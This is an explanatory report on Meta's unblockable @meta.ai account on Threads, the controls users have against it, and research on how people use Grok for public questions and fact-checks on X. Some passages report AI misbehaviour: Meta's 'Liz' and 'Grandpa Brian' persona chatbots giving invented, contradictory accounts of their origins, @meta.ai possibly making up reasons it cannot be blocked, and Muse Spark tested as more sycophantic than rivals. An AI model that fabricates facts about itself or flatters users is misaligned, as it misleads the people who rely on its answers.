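The note is poor evidence about the replies on Threads, though. Hardly anybody had used them yet, so it must have been based on a judgement of Meta AI elsewhere, and it is unclear whose. As of September, Meta showed published notes only to people in the United States. If the same was true in May, nobody who could tag the assistant could see the warning. A note can also disappear during its first two weeks if new ratings change the balance, so the screenshot doesn't show how long this one lasted.

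### How much a million posts can show

The million is a count of posts, and one person can write many of them. Threads counted posts about the topic without explaining how it groups them, so the total presumably includes jokes, news reports and the occasional defence of Meta. Some coverage treated them all as protests. In *Meta's Unblockable AI Bot Sparks User Revolt on Threads*, on the consumer technology site Gadget Review, da Costa wrote of "over one million protest posts".

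Even if every post had come from a different angry person, they would have been only about 0.2% of the 500 million people who use Threads in a month. Some of the other 99.8% may also have disliked the account, since many people on a social network rarely post and might have scrolled past it. The number of posts is good evidence that the subject was very prominent for a day, but almost no evidence of how many users want a block button.

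The posts came from people who chose to comment, and a trending topic attracts more of them. A user who sees the topic may check the menu, find that the complaint is true and add another post. Reporters then picked the most quotable replies. The ones they printed are in English, and the reporters didn't say whether any of the writers lived in a test country. People in Mexico or Malaysia, who could try the assistant, may have felt quite differently about it.

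Some quoted users had complaints that a block button would not have resolved. One asked Meta to deal with "the bot and bigot problem first", and another wrote "Nobody wants this." General distrust of AI probably also contributed, since MediaPost and Engadget both mentioned Grok's public failures in their launch coverage.

Most of the protesters couldn't use the feature, but their objections still matter because posts on Threads cross borders. If somebody in Mexico tags @meta.ai under a post written in Canada, the Canadian author presumably gets a public AI answer beneath the post without having access to the assistant. These users could judge whether they wanted the account around, but they had no experience of how good its answers were.

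The threats to leave are even harder to assess. Threads had more monthly users in June than in February, so there was no visible exodus, but tens of thousands of people could easily have left without noticeably changing a total that large. Monthly user counts also don't measure whether people who stayed posted less.

A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen Threads users would estimate the share who want a block button to within about three percentage points, and it would include people who never post. It would need separate samples in the test countries and would have to ask whether people had seen a reply from @meta.ai, whether they had asked for one and whether they had tried to get rid of the account. Someone who objects to AI on principle and someone who received a bad answer may both tick "dislike", but Meta would have to do different things to satisfy them.

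Meta could measure users' reactions through their behavior as well as through surveys. It could give the feature to a random half of users and compare how often the two halves post, mute accounts or leave. People without the feature would still see answers that others requested, however, so the comparison would understate the feature's effect. Comparing whole countries or separate communities would reduce that problem. Meta could also give a random group a working block button and count how many people use it. It must already know how many people have muted @meta.ai, but it has not published that figure.

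### What each control does

Meta responded to the protest by saying that users had other controls. Suppose a woman in Singapore posts that a train line has stopped running, and a stranger replies "@meta.ai is this true?" The assistant answers under the stranger's question, but the woman did not ask for the answer and wants it removed.

| Control | What it removes | What remains in her case |
|---|---|---|
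| Block (not offered for @meta.ai) | The account's access to her posts, and everyone else's view of its replies to them | Probably the stranger's question, without an answer |
| Mute | The account's posts and replies from her own feed | The answer, for everybody else |
| "Not interested" | Nothing for certain, but Meta's recommendations take it into account | The answer, for everybody |
| Hiding a reply | The reply, for everyone except her and whoever wrote it | Any answers under her other posts, until she hides those too |

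Instagram's *Share fresh takes and connect through conversation with Threads* describes how blocking works for ordinary accounts. Such a block stops the other account from mentioning or messaging the user. Meta could design a different block for an assistant.

Muting is much weaker than blocking. The only effect listed on Instagram's help page on muting is that a muted account's threads and replies stay out of the user's feed. On X, replies from muted accounts also disappear when a user opens a conversation, according to X's help page. If muting on Threads covers only the feed, the woman in Singapore could still see the answer each time she opened her own post. Muting would not hide it from her readers in either case.

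"Not interested" is weaker still. Meta's *User Control* describes it as feedback on a post recommended by Meta's software. It might reduce the number of Meta AI posts in a user's feed, which is a reasonable remedy for someone who finds them tedious, but it doesn't stop a stranger from summoning Meta AI under that user's posts.

Hiding the reply comes closest to what she wants. When she hides a reply manually, it moves to a covered section at the bottom of the thread where, according to another Instagram help page, only she and its writer can see it. But she has to notice the reply first, and other people may have read it by then.

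Users may also be unable to hide a Meta AI answer on its own. Meta's *Reply Management*, a guide for developers who build tools for Threads, explains that these tools can hide a direct reply to a post, along with everything beneath it, but cannot hide a deeper reply by itself. When someone replies to a post with a question for Meta AI, the answer appears beneath that question. With such a tool, the poster could hide the answer only by also hiding the question and any useful replies other people had written below it. Meta told Engadget that people can hide replies to their own posts when somebody brings in the AI, so the app may offer a more precise option, but Meta has not described one.

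A Threads user can also restrict replies in advance. She can limit them to followers or to people she follows, and the developer guide describes a setting that holds replies until she approves them. These limits would keep most strangers from tagging the assistant under her posts, but they would also keep out those strangers' ordinary replies. It is unclear whether the limits apply to @meta.ai itself when a permitted follower tags it.

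Users might also be able to hide Meta AI's replies indirectly, through the Hidden Words filter. If a user added "@meta.ai" to her list, Threads should move a stranger's question that mentions the account to the covered section, and the answer might go with it. Meta did not suggest this to the users who protested, and nobody appears to have reported whether it works.

### Whether a platform's own bot should be exempt

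The case for letting users block @meta.ai starts from its resemblance to an ordinary account, since it has a profile, posts, and appears among people's replies. Users can block other accounts on Threads without giving a reason, and Meta presents this as a matter of principle. Ten weeks before the test, it updated its *User Control* page, where it promises that people will be in charge of "the ways in which you'd like to interact with other accounts". That promise makes it awkward for Meta to exempt its own account from blocking.

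The Next Web also objects on grounds of consent. People can choose whether to message an assistant in private, but in the test countries AI posts appear in the feed whether people want them or not, and the available controls only make them less visible. Da Costa worries that the exemption could spread to Instagram and Facebook if Meta keeps it. He also writes that X has no equivalent restriction on blocking Grok. If he is right, a public assistant can apparently operate even when users are able to block it. He doesn't address the more difficult case, in which somebody else tags Grok under the post of a person who has blocked it.

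One argument against letting users block @meta.ai is that it is a feature of the app, like the search bar, even though it has a profile. Nobody expects to block the search bar. People who dislike it can choose not to use it, and Meta has no duty to remove it for them. This comparison fits private chats well but public replies badly, because a search bar does not publish its results under a stranger's post.

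A better argument for the exemption is that it protects the interests of other readers. An ordinary block hides an account's replies from everyone, so without the exemption, someone spreading a false rumour could block @meta.ai beforehand, and readers who asked whether the rumour was true would see no answer. Meta has guarded against this in Community Notes, where the author of a post can ask for another review of a note but cannot remove it.

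However, authors can already hide @meta.ai's corrections from everyone, so withholding the block button protects corrections only from authors who don't notice them or don't bother to hide them. The argument for withholding it also assumes that the corrections are right. If the trains in Singapore really have stopped and the assistant denies it, the author and her readers have good reason to want the answer gone.

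Much of the disagreement arises because blocking an account both hides it from the person who blocks it and keeps it away from that person's posts. Meta could offer only the first, by hiding @meta.ai's replies throughout the app from anyone who asks while other people continue to see them. X's mute button already does something close to this inside conversations. Hiding the replies would probably satisfy many of the people who protested in May. Whether authors should also be able to keep the assistant out of their threads is harder to decide, and depends a good deal on how accurate its replies are.

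### Two earlier AI accounts

Meta had faced a similar complaint before. In late December 2024, one of its vice presidents told the Financial Times that the company was rolling out AI products with bios, profile pictures and the ability to generate content. Ma (2025) recounts in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them* that users and journalists then began questioning some AI profiles already on Meta's platforms.

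One of them, "Liz", had the profile of a "Black queer momma". When Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah asked about its creators, the chatbot listed ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man. It had told a white friend of Attiah's that it was Italian American. CNN's Allison Morrow questioned "Grandpa Brian", supposedly a retired entrepreneur born in Harlem in 1938. It first claimed that its identity drew on a real man named Brian and 99 other people, then that its biography was entirely fictional.

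People had also found that they could not block these accounts. A Meta spokeswoman told CNN that the company had "identified the bug" affecting blocks and was removing the accounts to fix it. Deleting accounts is a drastic way to fix a blocking bug, so the embarrassing conversations probably influenced the decision at least as much. By calling the problem a bug, Meta implied that people ought to be able to block an AI account. Sixteen months later, it launched an AI account that people couldn't block and directed them to mute it instead.

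Bluesky, a smaller rival of X and Threads, differed from Meta by letting users block its AI assistant's account. Jay Graber, Bluesky's former chief executive and now its chief innovation officer, announced the assistant as a tool to help people build custom feeds. According to Engadget, the account had posted only an introduction when it became the second most blocked on the network, behind that of US Vice President JD Vance.

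As with the protest on Threads, the assistant's performance can't have caused the blocks, because Bluesky had not yet launched the assistant. A ranking by blocks is harder to inflate than a trend, since an angry user can write twenty posts but block an account only once. The ranking still leaves out indifferent users, and Bluesky's users may be more hostile to AI than those on Threads. Engadget doesn't give the number of blocks, so the share of Bluesky's users who took part is also unclear.

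### Meta's response

Meta's fullest public reply came from a spokesperson, Christine Pai, who told Peters that anyone who wanted to see fewer replies from @meta.ai could mute or hide them, or choose "Not interested". Her reply did not explain why Meta had withheld the block button. Bell had asked Meta that question, but her report contains no answer. Pai said that people could manage their experience "during the test", which leaves Meta free to add a block later.

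The assistant itself gave the closest thing to an explanation. According to Whatschat, when a user asked why nobody could block it, @meta.ai's reply began "Yep, you can't block me on Threads right now" and described the assistant as a built-in feature that people could mute. Meta may have supplied that explanation in the assistant's instructions, or the model may equally have made up something plausible, as the chatbot behind "Grandpa Brian" did when Morrow asked about its origins. The reply is therefore not reliable evidence of Meta's reasons.

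Any fuller account of those reasons is inference. Meta most likely wanted to keep its future audience. Somebody in Canada who blocked the account in May might never see an improved version if the feature arrived there a year later. Meta may also have wanted to avoid Bluesky's experience, in which the number of blocks became the news. There may also be a technical reason, because blocking a Threads profile also blocks the connected Instagram account. If @meta.ai has one, a block might interfere with the assistant there. None of these would be a strong reason to refuse a control that only hides the replies from the person who uses it.

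In July, Meta responded to one complaint by introducing private chats, which suit people who would rather not question the assistant in public. Engadget noted at the time that people who wanted the account out of their feeds or away from their posts still could not block it.

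## Logs of Grok in use: what people ask and who sees the answers

How much @meta.ai's replies affect other users depends on what people ask it and how many others see the answers. Meta has published nothing about either, but several research teams have collected large samples of Grok's exchanges with users on X. These samples are the closest available substitute for logs of the Threads test, because they also record people asking a chatbot questions in public on a social network.

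### How researchers rebuild an exchange

X stores each reply with the identifier of the post it responds to, so a researcher who has one of Grok's answers can look up the question, then the post the question was about, known as the target post.

Bobek and colleagues worked backwards in this way, starting from Grok's answers. X caps the number of results per search, so they ran a separate search for each minute from 7 March to 28 May 2025. They dropped exchanges with a missing question or answer, threads that Grok had started, and replies by other bots. That left 169,137 question-and-answer pairs, with 69,157 target posts.

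They then had an LLM, Google's Gemma 3, label the purpose, topic and language of each question. To check the labels, two research assistants labeled 500 of the pairs themselves. Measured against their labels, the model's balanced accuracy averaged about 77% for purpose and 76% for topic, where guessing would score 50%. The two assistants also disagreed with each other fairly often, especially about topics. The labels are good enough to show that one purpose is much more common than another, but differences of a point or two mean little.

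In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) studied a later period, from August to November 2025. They collected about 500 English-language exchanges a day, 41,735 in total, taking more from Grok's busiest hours. They read several hundred conversations to draw up a list of uses, then used an LLM to apply it to the rest. They also checked how many views each answer had after 48 hours.

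Wack and Warren started from the questions instead, taking a random tenth of the replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained "is this true", "is this correct", "fact-check this" or "fact check this". They removed questions about deleted posts. They also removed questions about replies, because volunteers rarely write Community Notes on replies. They then matched the remaining 29,294 posts to X's public record of every note.

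| | Bobek and colleagues | Mei and colleagues | Wack and Warren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | March to May 2025 | August to November 2025 | January and February 2026 |
| Sample | 169,137 answered questions | 41,735 answered questions | 36,675 verification requests |
| Languages | All | English | Requests with English phrases |
| Share asking for a fact-check | 17.8% | 21.7% | All, by design |
| Median wait for an answer | 2.68 minutes | Not given | 59 seconds |
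| Median views of an answer | 44 | 20 | Not given |

The first two samples contain only questions that Grok answered. Using X's own counts, Mei and colleagues found that only about 62% of posts mentioning @grok got a reply. Some of the remaining posts may not have needed one, and non-paying users had tighter limits on how often they could use Grok. Still, many people who tag a public assistant may get no reply, and nobody knows how often that happens on Threads.

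### What people ask

Most people use Grok to respond to someone else's post. In the sample collected by Bobek and colleagues, 79.8% of questions were replies in existing threads, and the rest began new ones. The most common purpose was to get information (36.6%), followed by verification (17.8%), debate (12.5%) and humour (9.9%). Only 4.4% asked Grok to explain, summarise or translate a particular post, which is perhaps the closest match to the "context" that Meta advertises.

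The share of verification requests depends heavily on how verification is defined. Renault and colleagues reported 7.6%, less than half the figure from Bobek and colleagues. Mei and colleagues got 21.7% when they let one exchange count as several uses, but when they assigned Grok only one role per exchange, it was a "truth arbiter" in only 11.2% of them. Verification is a common use of a public assistant, but not the main one.

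Mei and colleagues found that users asked Grok to support their argument in 18.9% of exchanges and argued with Grok itself in another 13.5%. One user asked it for the names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten at a time, and used the lists to make a point in public. People rarely have a reason to ask for this kind of support in a private chat, where there is nobody else to persuade.

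An assistant that agrees too easily would do badly in these exchanges. Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy from Grok, which often defended its answers when users pushed back, though they based this on reading conversations and did not measure a rate. Grok may be a poor guide to @meta.ai in this respect, because in Meta's own tests the April version of Muse Spark was more sycophantic than the rival models Meta compared it with.

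Politics was the most common topic in the sample from Bobek and colleagues, at 38.0% of exchanges, followed by entertainment at 35.5%. Science and the economy each came up in about 22%, war in 9.5% and health in 8.7%. An exchange could have more than one topic.

For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 threads involving Grok and found that national politics, wars and vaccine safety were among the most frequent subjects. They describe a user who asked Grok which of three Nigerian presidential candidates a voter should choose on competence and credibility. Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". A fact-checker could not mark that answer right or wrong, but it could easily matter more to readers than a wrong date would.

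Most users seem to try Grok only occasionally. Bobek and colleagues report that 76.8% of the people in their sample asked a single question, while only 1.46% asked five or more. The true share of one-time users is probably lower, perhaps by a lot, because the sample contains only some of Grok's answers. If it included one exchange in twenty, for example, someone who had asked ten questions and appeared in the sample would have about an 80% chance of appearing only once.

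Debate made up 18.6% of the questions from people who appeared more than once, compared with 10.3% for people who appeared once. The repeat users also asked for verification less often. If the same thing happens on Threads, the heaviest users of @meta.ai will tend to be people who are already in an argument.

### Who sees the answers

Very few people see a typical Grok answer. In the study by Bobek and colleagues, the median answer had 44 impressions (times the post appeared on a screen) and no likes, reposts or replies. Mei and colleagues found a median of 20 views after 48 hours. The posts that started those conversations had a median of 39,304 views.

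Mei and colleagues offer some reasons for this gap. People who tag Grok have far fewer followers than the people whose threads they join. They also arrive late, a median of 7.8 hours after the first post, when most readers have left the thread. About half of their questions are deep in a thread, where a reader would have to scroll past other replies to see them.

A few answers in the same sample were seen by many people, which raised the average to 147 views, about seven times the median. Grok was posting roughly 8,000 answers an hour in English at the time, so at that average its English answers would have collected close to 30 million views a day. A single wrong answer usually reaches a few dozen people at most, but a mistake the model repeats could reach a very large number.

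Readers also respond less to Grok than to one another. Migliarini and colleagues compared replies within the same conversation and estimated that Grok's replies received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than those written by people. They suggest that Grok's neutral tone and lack of a social identity discourage people from responding. Grok's answers may also often end the exchange because the person who asked got what they wanted.

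Their sample probably leans towards popular threads. Grok's answers in it averaged 38.8 likes, compared with 0.78 in the sample from Mei and colleagues, who spread their collection evenly across three months. Comparing Grok with people is still informative, since both were replying in the same threads, but the average of 38.8 is a poor guide to how many likes an ordinary answer gets.

None of these studies can show who the viewers were. Some of the 20 or 44 views must have come from the person who asked, and some probably came from the person who wrote the target post, who would normally get a notification. The woman in Singapore whose post about a stopped train drew an AI answer may take little comfort in its being seen by only 40 people if they were everyone reading her thread.

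### Answers compared with Community Notes

Grok answers far more questions than Community Notes does because it responds without having to select what to check or needing people to agree first. Of the 29,294 posts that Wack and Warren studied, 15.6% had at least one note written by volunteers, but X was displaying a note on only 3.3%. Grok had given at least 30,390 answers about the same posts, or roughly thirty for every post with a displayed note.

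Bobek and colleagues found even less overlap. Of the posts that people asked Grok about, 11.2% had a request for a note, 4.9% had a note written by volunteers, and 0.9% had a note that raters found helpful enough to display. Their sample included jokes and general questions, which rarely call for a correction. Among posts that people had asked Grok to verify, 2.2% had a displayed note, which is much closer to the later figure.

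Volunteers concentrate on popular posts. When Wack and Warren divided the posts they studied into fifths by number of likes, 34.4% of the most-liked fifth had a note, compared with 1.2% of the least-liked. This is a sensible use of limited time, but someone who doubts a post with 150 likes will almost never find a note there, whereas an assistant will answer under both popular and unpopular posts.

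Volunteers had written notes on about a fifth of the posts about health, crime or politics, but only about a ninth of those about sport or the economy.

The questions people ask Grok don't seem to influence volunteers. After accounting for a post's popularity, subject and other features, Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between the number of questions about the post and its chance of getting a note request or a displayed note. They suggest using the questions to help identify posts that need attention. Indicator's public tracker, described in *Who gets Grokked the most*, does something similar. It lists the posts that draw the most English-language verification requests, along with Grok's median answer and the status of any notes.

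### Doubts about true posts

Wack and Warren argue that a long list of verification requests under a post is much weaker evidence of falsehood than it looks. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and rated 51.4% of them true.

They start from the fact that people can be wrong by believing something false or by doubting something true. They cite a meta-analysis of 67 articles, which found that people were worse at recognising true news than false news. If half of the posts people question are true, a system that only flags falsehoods does nothing to resolve doubts about that half.

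Community Notes is such a system, because X does not display notes that confirm a post. Wack and Warren found 2,981 of these hidden notes, more than a quarter of all the notes on the posts in their sample. Raters marked them "helpful" 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for notes calling a post misleading, so low ratings don't explain why readers never see them.

Professional fact-checkers also publish few confirmations. Wack and Warren calculated that 8% of the verdicts in a collection of fact-checks from 39 organisations were "true". Organisations with limited staff have good reason to focus on damaging falsehoods, but readers can't tell whether a post without a published verdict was checked and found accurate or never checked.

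The 51.4% figure is based on Grok's own verdicts, so it is only as reliable as they are. An LLM did most of the sorting of answers, which also took some judgement. In a check of 100 answers, it agreed with each of two human coders 74% of the time, although nearly all the disagreements were about whether an answer was mixed or clear.

Deleted posts could also bias the result. About 11.5% of the posts had disappeared by the time Wack and Warren collected them, and people may be quicker to delete a false post than a true one. Insincere questions seem to matter less. An LLM judged about a quarter of the requests to be rhetorical or not really questions, but excluding those requests raised the share of true posts only slightly, to 53.2%.

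A bigger difficulty is that a post can be true and still mislead. X displayed 171 notes on posts that Grok had judged true. In 57.3% of them, the volunteers said the post's central claim was false, so either they or Grok had made a mistake. In another 37.4%, they accepted or didn't address the central claim but objected to something else, such as the framing, missing context or a fact that had since gone out of date. If somebody asks whether such a post is true, "yes" is correct but leaves out the problem the volunteers raised.

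The basic finding probably still holds, because Grok's share of true verdicts would have to be badly wrong for doubts about true posts to be rare. Much of @meta.ai's work on Threads may therefore be confirming true posts. When it wrongly rejects one, it embarrasses an author who did nothing wrong, which is a different harm from letting a rumour pass.

### Speed and outside checking

In early 2026, Grok's median delay in answering was 59 seconds, and half of its answers took between 45 and 75 seconds. Bobek and colleagues found a longer median of 2.68 minutes, but their data came from the spring of 2025 and covered every kind of question, not just verification requests. Grok may have become faster since then, or verification requests may take less time to answer.

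But the delay that matters to most readers starts when the post appears. People asked Grok to verify a post a median of 6 hours after it appeared, later than they asked any other kind of question. For posts that received notes, volunteers wrote the first one after a median of 10 hours, and the first displayed note appeared after 21 hours. Grok's replies therefore come much earlier than displayed notes, but both usually arrive after many people have read the post.

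Wack and Warren's timings help explain why notes take so long. On posts that had a note, the first was written a median of half an hour after the first question to Grok, and in 45.5% of cases a volunteer had written one before anyone asked. Displayed notes appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question, and 5.7% appeared before it. These figures come from overlapping but different groups of posts, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. Still, they suggest that volunteers notice doubtful posts about as quickly as Grok's users do, and that most of the delay comes from waiting for enough raters to agree.

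That wait also makes a displayed note more trustworthy, because raters who often disagree have to approve it first. Nobody has to approve Grok's answer before it appears, and according to Wack and Warren, only 30.4% of its answers linked to or named a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, with phrases such as "reports indicate" that don't give a reader anything to look up, and 9.8% offered no evidence.

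Notes and Grok's answers also differ in reach, since everyone who sees a post after its note appears can read the note. In the data from Bobek and colleagues, posts with a displayed note averaged 4.2 million impressions. If even a tenth of those came after the note appeared, the note would have had about 420,000 chances to correct somebody, compared with 44 for a typical answer from Grok.

For a person with a question, Grok is more useful than a note that will probably never appear, but a note that comes in time is much more useful to everyone else reading a popular false post. Few people see Grok's answers, which limits both the harm from its mistakes and the good from its corrections.

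One way to get some of both is to let an AI write the notes and people judge them. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested this for three months on X with an LLM system that searched the web and X, examined images and video, and submitted notes through X's feature for AI writers. Such systems are already common. The paper cites an Indicator article titled "8 AI bots now write 50% of X's community notes". AI writers will probably do more to increase the number of posts with notes than to shorten the wait for display, because writing was not the slowest step and display still depends on raters.

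As a simpler improvement, Bobek and colleagues suggest that the assistant mention any existing note in its answer. They also recommend that platforms state more clearly how uncertain AI answers are. Both changes would be easy to make, but the first would have helped only a small minority of the people who asked Grok for a fact-check, because few of the posts they asked about had a note displayed at the time.

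### What may differ on Threads

As of September, Meta was still showing published Community Notes only in the United States, so people in the test countries may not have this slower, more carefully checked alternative. A reader in Argentina who doubts a post on Threads would have to rely on @meta.ai, other users' replies and whatever professional fact-checkers have covered. A wrong answer from @meta.ai would also be less likely to appear near a note contradicting it.

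Meta AI's answers could reach more people on Threads than Grok's do on X. Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system* describes models that predict which content each person will find most relevant, and the feed can show people posts from accounts they don't follow. Replies from @meta.ai appear to be eligible, since Ammon News' *Threads users can now chat with Meta AI in their DMs* (2026) relays advice for users who want to see fewer Meta AI replies "in their feed". However, X also recommends posts, and most of Grok's answers still went almost unseen. A few dozen views is a reasonable first guess for a typical answer on Threads, but it could be far too low if Meta promotes the feature.

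The people who question Grok are not representative of the public. Wack and Warren note that Renault and colleagues found a Republican skew among people who asked Grok for fact-checks and a Democratic one among those who asked Perplexity on the same network. This American partisan divide is of little help in predicting who will tag @meta.ai in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia. Mei and colleagues sorted Grok's users by their profile descriptions and found that football fans were the largest group. That finding may be the most transferable, since Mexico and Argentina also have many football fans.

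Meta is steering people towards lighter subjects. According to WeRSM's *Threads Is Testing Its Own Version Of The Grok Moment*, users can ask about trends, news, sport, entertainment and recommendations. The Verge Today's *Meta ai threads account block* describes a pinned video on the @meta.ai profile with sample questions about the matcha craze and how to pronounce "Cannes". If people follow these suggestions, politics will make up less than the 38% of questions it does on X, and wrong answers will usually matter less. But four in five questions to Grok were replies to existing posts, so the posts people see on Threads will probably influence their questions more than a pinned video.

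People on Threads can already get answers to some of the lighter questions without the assistant. Social Media Today reports that Threads began showing AI-written summaries of trending topics in the United States and later added them in Japan, Vietnam, Taiwan and Brazil. None of those is a test country. If people in the test countries don't have the summaries, they have more reason to ask @meta.ai why everyone is talking about something.

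English accounted for just under half of the questions in the sample from Bobek and colleagues. Spanish made up 9.3% and Arabic 5.3%, or about 15,700 and 9,000 questions. Spanish and Arabic are the main languages of three of the five test countries, but the study doesn't report whether their speakers used Grok differently. Someone could check this with the existing data, and the result would be a better guide to the Threads test than the overall averages. Much less information is available for Malay, which the study doesn't list separately.

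WeRSM, citing TechCrunch, also reports that @meta.ai answers in the language of the original post. If "the original post" means the first post in the thread rather than the question, someone who asks in English about a Malay post would get an answer in Malay. That would suit the other readers but not necessarily the person who asked.

**Unprompted posts.** The logs are least useful for anything @meta.ai posts on its own initiative. Grok's account also posts unprompted, but Bobek and colleagues removed threads that it had started, and Mei and colleagues collected only its replies. They do mention a marketing video that the Grok account posted on 27 August 2025. It received more than 78 million views, and mentions of Grok rose sharply over the following days. A post from an assistant's own account can evidently reach millions of times as many people as a typical answer, so even a few from @meta.ai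 could account for most of what Threads users see of it.

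## Studies of accuracy and of effects on belief

People often ask public assistants whether a post is true. Researchers have studied how often Grok and other chatbots answer correctly and whether readers believe the answers, and several accuracy audits have included Meta AI.

### What an agreement rate measures

Researchers rarely have a set of correct answers for the posts that people argue about, so they usually ask professional fact-checkers to judge the same posts and count how often the assistant's verdict matches theirs. This measures agreement with the fact-checkers, which is not quite the same as accuracy.

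An agreement rate counts every difference between an assistant's answer and a fact-checker's as a mismatch, even when the assistant has not made a mistake. Suppose a post says that murders in a town doubled last year, and they did rise, from two to four. If the assistant calls the post false, it is wrong. If it says "true" and the fact-checker says "mostly true", they may differ only because they had different labels to choose from. If the assistant says "true" and the fact-checker says "misleading" because the numbers are so small, they disagree about what the post implies, and both answers are defensible.

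The choice of labels can change the result a lot. Two people checked 100 of Grok's answers for Wack and Warren, labelling only what Grok had said, which is much easier than deciding whether it was right. They agreed on 84% of the answers when they could choose "mixed" or "declined" as well as "true" or "false", but on 99% of the answers that both labelled either true or false.

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, uses six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 LLMs, including some of Meta's, predicted PolitiFact's label for more than 6,000 claims. The models did poorly. Reasoning hardly helped, and web search helped only moderately, although PolitiFact's verdicts were on the web. Giving the models PolitiFact's own summaries, which is close to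 giving them the answers, more than tripled their average score.

A model that chose "False" where PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire" wouldn't mislead anyone, so a low score on this test doesn't mean most of the answers were harmful. A fairer benchmark is how often fact-checkers using the same labels agree with one another.

### How often Grok matches fact-checkers

Renault, Mosleh and Rand made that comparison in *@Grok Is This True?* Most of the requests to Grok and Perplexity in their data concerned politics, economics and current events, and human fact-checkers rated a sample of the posts. The researchers have revised the paper since they released it in February 2026, and the results have changed:

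| | February 2026 draft | September 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |

In the February draft, Grok and Perplexity's bot (57.7%) both did significantly worse than a second fact-checker would have. In the revision, which Wack and Warren summarise, Grok disagreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker did. That change came more from the fact-checkers, whose agreement with one another fell by almost five points, than from Grok. With only 188 posts, either figure could easily be off by several points.

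Even if Grok disagrees with fact-checkers as often as fact-checkers disagree with each other, it may still be less reliable. Two fact-checkers who disagree have usually both looked at the evidence and weighed it differently, while a chatbot may disagree because it invented an event. Someone would have to read each disagreement to find out the cause.

In the February draft, Renault and colleagues also tested versions of Grok that software developers can use directly, outside X's threads. These matched fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, at a rate not significantly different from the fact-checkers' own. Some of the public bot's mismatches may therefore have come from its instructions or from how much of the thread it received. Wack and Warren attribute the September figure to "Grok-3" but do not say whether this was the public bot, so part of the apparent improvement could come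 from a change in what the researchers tested. Muse Spark's accuracy could likewise differ from @meta.ai's.

Renault and colleagues also compared the two bots on posts that both had rated. The bots agreed on 52.6% of these posts and gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, on 13.6%. On the remaining third they differed by less, such as a clear verdict against a mixed one. Wack and Warren found much higher agreement when they asked a Perplexity model to check 600 of Grok's answers from early 2026. Among the posts the model could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. That comparison left out the uncertain cases, where most partial disagreements would be. Two chatbots may also agree on a wrong verdict if they read the same web pages.

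Of the posts that X's Community Notes volunteers had found misleading, the two bots called between 21% and 28% true. As with the posts that Wack and Warren examined, some of these were probably accurate but left out something important.

The paper also reports that Democrats and Republicans both asked more often about posts by Republicans, and that both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Professional fact-checkers and groups of ordinary raters produced the same result in earlier research, so it need not reflect bias in the bots. But users chose which posts to question, so the posts are a poor sample of what either party's supporters write. If @meta.ai rejected more posts from one Argentine party than from another, it would be just as hard to tell from the totals whether the assistant was biased.

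### What the rate means for 1,000 mentions

Bobek and colleagues classed 17.8% of questions as verification. At that rate, if Grok answered 1,000 mentions on X, users would be asking whether something was true in about 178 of them. At the February draft's agreement rate of 54.5%, about 81 of those 178 answers would differ from a fact-checker's verdict.

On these figures, Grok would differ from a fact-checker on 81 posts. A second fact-checker reviewing the same set of posts would differ from the first on about 64, so using Grok instead adds about 17 mismatches. With the September figures, Grok would differ on 75 and a second fact-checker on 72, so Grok adds about three. With the 7.6% share that Renault and colleagues reported, there would be only 76 requests and, at the February rate, about 35 mismatches.

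These numbers are not forecasts for Threads, where the model, the countries and probably the mix of questions are different. The agreement rate comes from English posts, many of them about American politics, and could be higher or lower for rumours about Mexican football. The illustration also leaves out the other 822 mentions, although Grok can also give wrong answers to questions that do not count as requests for verification, such as when a law took effect.

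### Fact-checks that people review first

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* tested LLM-written Community Notes from November 2025 to January 2026, with real raters instead of paid participants.

The system received posts that enough users had flagged as possibly misleading. A version of Grok searched for evidence, and then OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether each post needed a note. It rejected 29.0% of the posts as unlikely to mislead and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. It wrote notes for the rest, and software checked their links, length and wording before submission. X labelled the notes as written by AI.

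The researchers submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts and compared them with 1,332 notes that people had written on posts in the same sample. In total, 42,521 raters gave 108,169 ratings. X estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, which in practice roughly separates left from right. The table gives the average share of ratings per note that were "helpful":

| Raters | Notes by the LLM | Notes by people |
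|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Raters in all three groups preferred the LLM's notes on average, although the difference was smallest among raters on the right. Raters were more likely to say that the LLM's notes had good sources and less likely to call them argumentative. The LLM did especially well on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

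The advantage is much smaller in direct comparisons. When the same person rated an LLM's note and a human's note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71.0% of the time. The LLM's note was rated higher in 15.8% of cases and the human's in 13.2%. When the researchers compared X's helpfulness scores for notes on the same post and gave every post equal weight, the LLM's note scored higher only 46.4% of the time. These results suggest that raters found the LLM's notes about as good as the human ones, and perhaps slightly better.

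Despite the good ratings, X displayed only 13.1% of the LLM's notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. The LLM could write a note only after users had flagged a post, while people could write one as soon as they saw the post. On posts with both kinds of note, people had written 66.0% of their notes before the LLM's arrived. The later notes got fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51.

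X's scoring system makes this delay costly. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the model, which predicts each rating as a sum:

*rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

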